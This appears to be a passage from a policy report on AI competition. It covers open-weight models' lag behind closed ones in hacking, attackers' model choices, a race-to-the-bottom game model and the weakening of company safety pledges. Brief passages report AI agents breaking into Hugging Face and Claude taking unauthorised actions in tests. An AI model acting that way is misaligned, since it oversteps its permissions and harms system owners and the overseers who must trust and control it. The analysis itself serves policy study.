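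Moving its headquarters would not have helped OpenAI much, because the AI Act also covers foreign suppliers. To escape the Act, it would have had to give up its European customers as well as its European offices. A move makes more sense for a company trying to escape its own government. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, apparently because of American restrictions on chips and on investment in Chinese AI. If Beijing began to refuse permission to publish weights, China would become the stricter country, and its developers might have a similar reason to leave.

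Computing is easier to move than a company. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres, where they could use Nvidia chips that American export controls kept out of China. Access to those chips is worth far more to them than freedom from safety tests, but the case shows that developers could easily avoid a rule that applied only to data centres inside one country. Training abroad would not get around a rule that applies to the finished model, as the EU's does.

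Abiri rejects the broader claim that a country must drop its safety rules to win the AI race. A few months of extra speed may not produce a lasting lead, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Abiri also argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment rather than slowing companies down, and credits environmental standards with helping to create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD.

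His first point is a strong argument against deregulation, but it also implies a limit on what regulation can achieve. If capabilities spread within months, a country cannot secure a lasting lead by abandoning its rules or keep a dangerous capability out of circulation for long by restricting its own companies. The second point is less convincing for frontier models. A carmaker that meets an emissions standard can still sell the car, while a frontier safety framework may require a developer to withhold its best product. The small effects of ordinary compliance costs are therefore weak evidence of how companies would respond to such a requirement. No frontier developer is yet known to have relocated to avoid safety tests, perhaps because no government has used such tests to permanently stop a valuable model.

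### What attackers are known to use

Most public evidence on which models attackers choose comes from single cases. Axios reports that in August 2026 researchers at Dream, a security company, found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is the software that directs a model, so the model itself may not have had open weights. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that relied on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen, and tentatively linked the malware to a Russian state group.

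Other attackers have used closed models despite the filters. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for much of a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. State hackers could surely have run an open model, so they presumably thought Claude's greater ability was worth the risk of detection. Such groups have more reason to switch to open models as those models improve.

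Nobody can calculate L by counting such reports. Closed developers monitor their services and publish some of the misuse they catch, whereas a model on a criminal's own computer leaves no record with any company. Published cases therefore overstate the share of misuse that involves closed models. Even victims may not know which kind of model was used. When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, for example, it could not tell whether the intruder was using a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open one.

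Researchers could learn more from sudden changes, such as a closed developer tightening its filters on a known date. They could look for a rise in attacks that show signs of open-model use, or check whether groups whose accounts were shut down kept operating. Companies hold most of the data needed for this and have seldom shared it.

The potential gains to an attacker from switching to open models are clearer. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of open models. Open models were also cheaper. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro got less far. An attacker who can afford many attempts may accept a weaker model.

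### The months that safeguards buy

The capability gap limits how long a closed developer's safeguards can keep an ability from people it does not trust. Suppose a closed model gains a new hacking skill in January, its developer filters it well, and an open model has the same skill by June. L for that skill would be low at first and could approach 1 once the open model had it. The safeguards would have delayed the harm by about five months, and the next advance would begin a new delay.

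Estimates of the gap range from three to seven months:

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks on networks | Almost 7 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 291 hacking tasks, by how long they take people | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | An index of general ability | 4 |
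| Sebastian Raschka, December 2026 | Scores for general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis | About 3 |

The Lyptus figure comes from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Epoch AI's hacking figure is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and Epoch AI publishes the general index separately. Raschka, an AI researcher and author, gives his in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

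Much of the difference comes from what the tests measure. The three hacking studies mostly give longer gaps than the two general measures, so an average across many subjects can make open models look closer than they are in hacking, the subject that matters here. Task length also matters. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 about as good as the best closed models of four months earlier on short tasks, but on long ones it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 for well-known tests and that this somewhat weakened it elsewhere. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, but the pattern in UK AISI's results is consistent with his suspicion. According to a comment under *How far behind are open models*, the gap was larger still on METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete, where Moonshot's Kimi K2 of November 2025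 matched Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months earlier.

The method also measures only gaps that open models have already closed. Researchers take a new open model, find the closed model with the same score and count the months between their releases. UK AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. But in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that the institute had recorded, and by July no open model had matched them. UK AISI warned that its estimate could not predict how long open models would take to catch up. Epoch AI found a longer gap in October, which may reflect this delay or the use of different tests.

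Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that such restrictions no longer matter much, because powerful hacking tools will reach everyone anyway. That would be right if the delay had no value, but UK AISI regards it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare, a longer version of the head start that Z.AI gave its security partners. The benefit again depends on how quickly fixes reach users. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. Four months is enough time to fix a browser, but it may not be enough to fix a hospital's old equipment.

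Delay helps less in biology because new vaccines and better ventilation take longer than four months, and countries may not start on them until they see a threat. None of these hacking estimates applies to biology, as UK AISI cautions about its own. Removing dangerous biological knowledge from an open model's training data would lower L more than improving a closed model's filters.

### Learning from a rival's answers

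Closed developers may be unintentionally helping open ones catch up. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to imitate them. The developer doesn't need the strong model's weights, and it saves much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the leading closed developers forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competing models.

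In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable to improve Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. He also alleged that Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia chips covered by export controls.

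Moonshot had little time to train Kimi K3 on Fable's answers. Anthropic offered Fable for three days in June and then from 1 July, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in the middle of July. That left less than three weeks to collect the answers and train on them. This might be enough to refine a nearly finished model, but most of Kimi K3's ability must have come from other sources, possibly including older Claude models.

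The Decoder uses distillation to explain why Kimi K3 comes close to the leading American models on general tests but is far behind them in hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about hacking, so a developer that trained its model on Claude's answers would get plenty of material on programming but little on attacks. If this explanation is right, the filters protect the public both by blocking attackers' requests now and by keeping the skill out of a rival model that attackers might download later.

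This is plausible, but the test results do not establish it. Kimi K3 still outperformed GLM-5.2 at hacking, and open models trail by more on long, difficult tasks in general, so the shortfall may have nothing to do with missing answers. One test would be to train one copy of a small model on a teacher's filtered answers and another on its unfiltered answers, then compare what they can do.

Even if the hypothesis is right, the second layer of protection lasts only until an open developer decides to teach its models the skill. Z.AI did that with GLM-5.3, which it announced within weeks of Kimi K3's test.

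## Competition and the weakening of commitments at leading companies

The capability gap also puts pressure on closed developers. A company whose rivals are a few months behind loses much of its lead whenever it stops to make a model safer. Other developers are unlikely to copy a promise after the companies that made it have dropped it. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. But within two months, OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some training.

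### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used game theory to study teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, x, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest x − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

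A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, but considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team leads the next by Δ. In equilibrium, when no team can gain by changing only its own choice, the leader's safety level is

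s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1,

and the probability of disaster is 1 − s.

For example, let team A have a capability of 0.9, team B 0.6, and enmity be 0.5. A's safety level is then its lead divided by the enmity, 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40%. A's speed is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so B could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, and a win would be worth less than 0.3 to B. Letting A win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to B, so B has no reason to cut. If A raised its safety to 0.8, its speed would drop to 0.1, and B could win with a safety level of almost 0.5. Winning would then be worth almost 0.5 to B, compared with 0.4 from A's victory, so B would race. A therefore stops at 0.6. Halving A's lead or doubling the enmity would lower A's safety level to 0.3 and raise the risk to 70%.

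The risk of disaster also depends on the number of teams and what they know. The table gives the average risk, calculated from the model's equilibria, when each team's capability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
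| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Extra teams usually increase the risk because they bring the top two closer in capability. If enmity is very low and teams know only their own capability, however, an extra team can slightly reduce the risk, since the best of a larger group is more capable. The risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their position, because they can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result, as they could if they knew a rival was just ahead. This suggests a drawback of frontier safety frameworks, which encourage companies to publish what their models can do. But developers already learn a lot from using each other's products, and at moderate enmity the risk is lower when teams know everyone's capability than when each knows only its own.

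### Where the model fails

In the model, safety always slows development, but carelessness can slow it too. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then had to check each workload before restarting it. Stronger isolation beforehand might well have taken less time.

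Safety can also attract staff and customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few had done so, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want. He also objects that the strategy works best if Anthropic stays near the front, so Anthropic speeds up the race for capability as well. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

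The hope of attracting good hires is probably an effective incentive for companies to adopt cheap, visible practices such as publishing test results. It is less likely to lead a rival to withhold its best model, because the lost income could far exceed the benefit of a few good hires.

The race model also assumes that teams choose their risks deliberately. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes a more gradual process. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had repeatedly found damaged seals in shuttle booster rockets. Each successful flight made the damage seem more acceptable, until engineers who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was unsafe. An AI company under pressure to release models could drift in the same way without anyone deciding to take a larger risk. Competition would still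 contribute to the drift, but removing one lax rival would not restore the old standard.

### How the promises changed

The four companies' policies show how promises about a company's own models came to depend on other people's.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: not to deploy a model whose risk stayed above "medium" after safeguards, nor develop one further if it stayed above "high" | April 2025: if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI may adjust its own requirements |
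| Google DeepMind | May 2024: to put work on hold, or take extra precautions, if a model reached a threshold before safeguards were ready | February 2025: adopting its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" |
| Anthropic | March 2025: not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels" | February 2026: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to its recommendations for the industry |
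| Meta | February 2025: to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if Meta could not reduce the risk | By July 2026: pause pledge weakened or voided, according to the Future of Life Institute |

Meta's promise depended on rivals from the start, because a model cannot uniquely enable something that another model already makes possible. To use its clause, OpenAI would have to confirm that the rival's release had really changed the risk, announce the adjustment, judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These limits are useful, but staying slightly safer than the least careful developer is a low standard. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across companies, as could happen with DeepSeek's levels.

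Anthropic made the most extensive change. The promise in the table comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made this exception part of the policy's basic design by separating what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

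For models that could dramatically accelerate AI research, Anthropic recommends much more to the industry than it promises to do itself. It recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of the model's behaviour and reports that outsiders review, but it does not promise that these measures will be enough.

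Version 3.0 also contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or will imminently have, such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed to show that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety and delay until it can.
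- If one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these requires a delay in a close race with one careless rival, the situation in which the race model predicts the most danger. Anthropic's promise to be fully cautious only when it has a clear lead also resembles team A's behaviour in the model. Because the promise no longer applies once the lead is gone, it cannot stop the race from lowering safety.

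Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each developer acts in its own interest and everyone ends up worse off. It argues that if it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose the ability to do safety research on leading models. This argument is sound if the careful company does improve safety elsewhere and the others would continue if it paused. But every company can make the same argument for itself, and a promise to pause is most useful when pausing would seriously hurt the company that made it.

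The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called such revisions a "moving goalpost" and said they had undermined frameworks across the industry. That seems right about the pause commitments. A foreign developer deciding whether to copy a threshold can now see that the company that set it may change it as its own models get close. However, Anthropic published its reasons and a list of changes. Stelling and colleagues point out that when other companies don't, outsiders struggle to tell adaptation from retreat. Anthropic also made a new promise to report regularly on the risks of its models. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet, which is fair for both what it removed and what it added.

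### Was foreign laxity the cause?

The timing is some evidence that Chinese competition caused the retreat. Google DeepMind published its new condition in February 2025, about two weeks after DeepSeek released R1, which surprised many people in the United States. But two weeks is very little time to redesign a safety policy, and the condition refers to organisations across the field, not to China.

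Anthropic's explanation is stronger evidence against the idea. It wrote that a situation in which rivals race ahead without strong safeguards "has not yet arisen", but that it wanted to prepare because this looked likely. Lax safety practices abroad therefore cannot have forced the change in February 2026, although the expectation of them may have contributed. Anthropic's closest competitors were also American, and one American rival, xAI, scored below the Chinese developers Z.AI and Alibaba in the Future of Life Institute's safety index.

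China features more prominently in arguments against slowing down. In an essay on how AI competition might look in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and says they have a substantial lead in computing power. A substantial lead weakens the case for relaxing safeguards, because a country that is well ahead can accept some delay. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei now similarly argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

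Thorbecke argues that recent steps by Chinese companies also undermine the excuse that America cannot slow down because of China. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, the first from a major Chinese AI company to include independent tests for frontier risks. Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed. These steps make it harder for American companies to justify weakening their policies further on the same grounds, but they do not show that the earlier fears were unreasonable, because they came after the companies had revised their policies.

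Domestic competition and approaching thresholds that would be expensive to meet probably explain the retreat better than foreign laxity. A company that had relaxed a safeguard because of a Chinese release should be able to name the model and the safeguard, and OpenAI's clause would require OpenAI to announce such a change. Anthropic named no model when it introduced version 3.0.

### The pauses of 2026

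The companies slowed down without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI said in its 18 August statement that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested smaller ones. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

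Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development in response to safety concerns. OpenAI did not make the pause conditional on other companies' actions. Liu reports that OpenAI again described a pause in internal training in a post on 18 November, possibly referring to the same episode.

Anthropic also paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

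On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay would last at least six weeks and that more than 100 technical staff would move to safety-related projects. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no specific incident had prompted it and the company wanted to hold itself "to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

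Six weeks is a significant delay in a close race. Estimates of Anthropic's lead over open-weight models range from three to seven months, so if the model's release slips by the same six weeks, the company loses about a fifth to a half of that lead. Its lead over OpenAI or Google may be much smaller. Anthropic had also gone public only eleven days earlier, so it had new shareholders to answer to.

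Amodei did not present the delay as an obligation under any of the three competitor commitments. It fits better with a sentence that Anthropic added to the policy in April. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says the commitments do not rule out caution in other circumstances, where it "would strongly consider pausing". Anthropic's practice was therefore stricter than its firm promises, which is the reverse of decoupling. However, a company can end a voluntary practice without breaking its policy.

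### What the companies say about a wider slowdown

Anthropic and OpenAI have both supported a broader slowdown, but their statements differ. In June, Anthropic proposed a global mechanism that could slow or pause development. Scientific American reports that the company set two conditions: the leading laboratories must take part, and there must be a credible way to show that they have slowed. At about the same time, OpenAI argued that no single laboratory, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

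Fortune (2026) reports that in August both companies endorsed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". In it, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if necessary. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that it was important to build tools for coordinating pacing "across labs and across countries". He did not name China in that remark, but Fortune interpreted the letter's call for coordination between countries as implying China.

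In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Amodei named China and proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei added that some agreements between companies would need government support for legal reasons, and that the steps need not happen strictly in order. Companies in democratic countries could therefore slow down before China agreed to do so.

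He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In its latest position, Anthropic favours a slower pace with a role for China and continued export controls on chips, but it does not promise to stop if China does.

Critics doubt the motives behind these calls. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when it asked everyone to slow down, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the June proposal came days after Anthropic reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. A leader benefits if its rivals slow down, but a sincere leader would make the same proposal. Accepting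 delays and independent evaluators is better evidence of sincerity than the essays, because the company gives something up by doing either.

### When conditions help

The race model shows why a conditional agreement could work. In the earlier example, A wins with a safety level of 0.6, and the result is worth 0.6 to A and 0.3 to B. If both teams agreed on complete safety, A would still win, but the result would be worth 1 to A and 0.5 to B. B would gain despite losing because the agreement would remove a 40% chance of disaster.

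But B would then be tempted to cheat. If A is completely safe, B could win with a safety level of almost 0.7, which is worth more to B than the 0.5 it gets by keeping the agreement, so A will agree only if it can check what B is doing. If enmity is 1, B gains nothing from the agreement, because it values A's victory at 0 however safe A's model is. Amodei's insistence that authoritarian states must not build AI first suggests considerable enmity, and Chinese officials may well feel the same about an American victory. Asking China to slow down while denying it chips also makes the offer look less like a bargain between equals.

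Conditional commitments can also leave every company waiting for another to act. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod described computer tournaments won by tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Two players who each waited for the other to cooperate first would never start. The Future of Life Institute made this complaint about the companies' positions in July, when no company had committed to move first and nobody had defined what would start or end a pause. In Granovetter's terms, a cascade can never finish if even two developers each wait for all the others.

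Treaties avoid this problem by letting members commit in advance. The Chemical Weapons Convention was to take effect 180 days after the sixty-fifth country ratified it, so a government could ratify early without being bound alone. AI developers could likewise sign an agreement that took effect once a named group, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, had signed and admitted evaluators. Thorbecke reports that Z.AI's co-founder Tang Jie has said AI systems able to improve themselves will require international cooperation. American companies could approach him, though his statement is far from a commitment.

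Anthropic's current clauses are poorly suited to reciprocity. Anthropic promises to match safer rivals only if all of them have strong safeguards, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether its conditions hold. Embedded evaluators could supply some of that information about American companies, but Anthropic would need something similar for Chinese ones. It could make reciprocity easier by announcing what evidence from DeepSeek or Moonshot would lead it to delay a model, and for how long.
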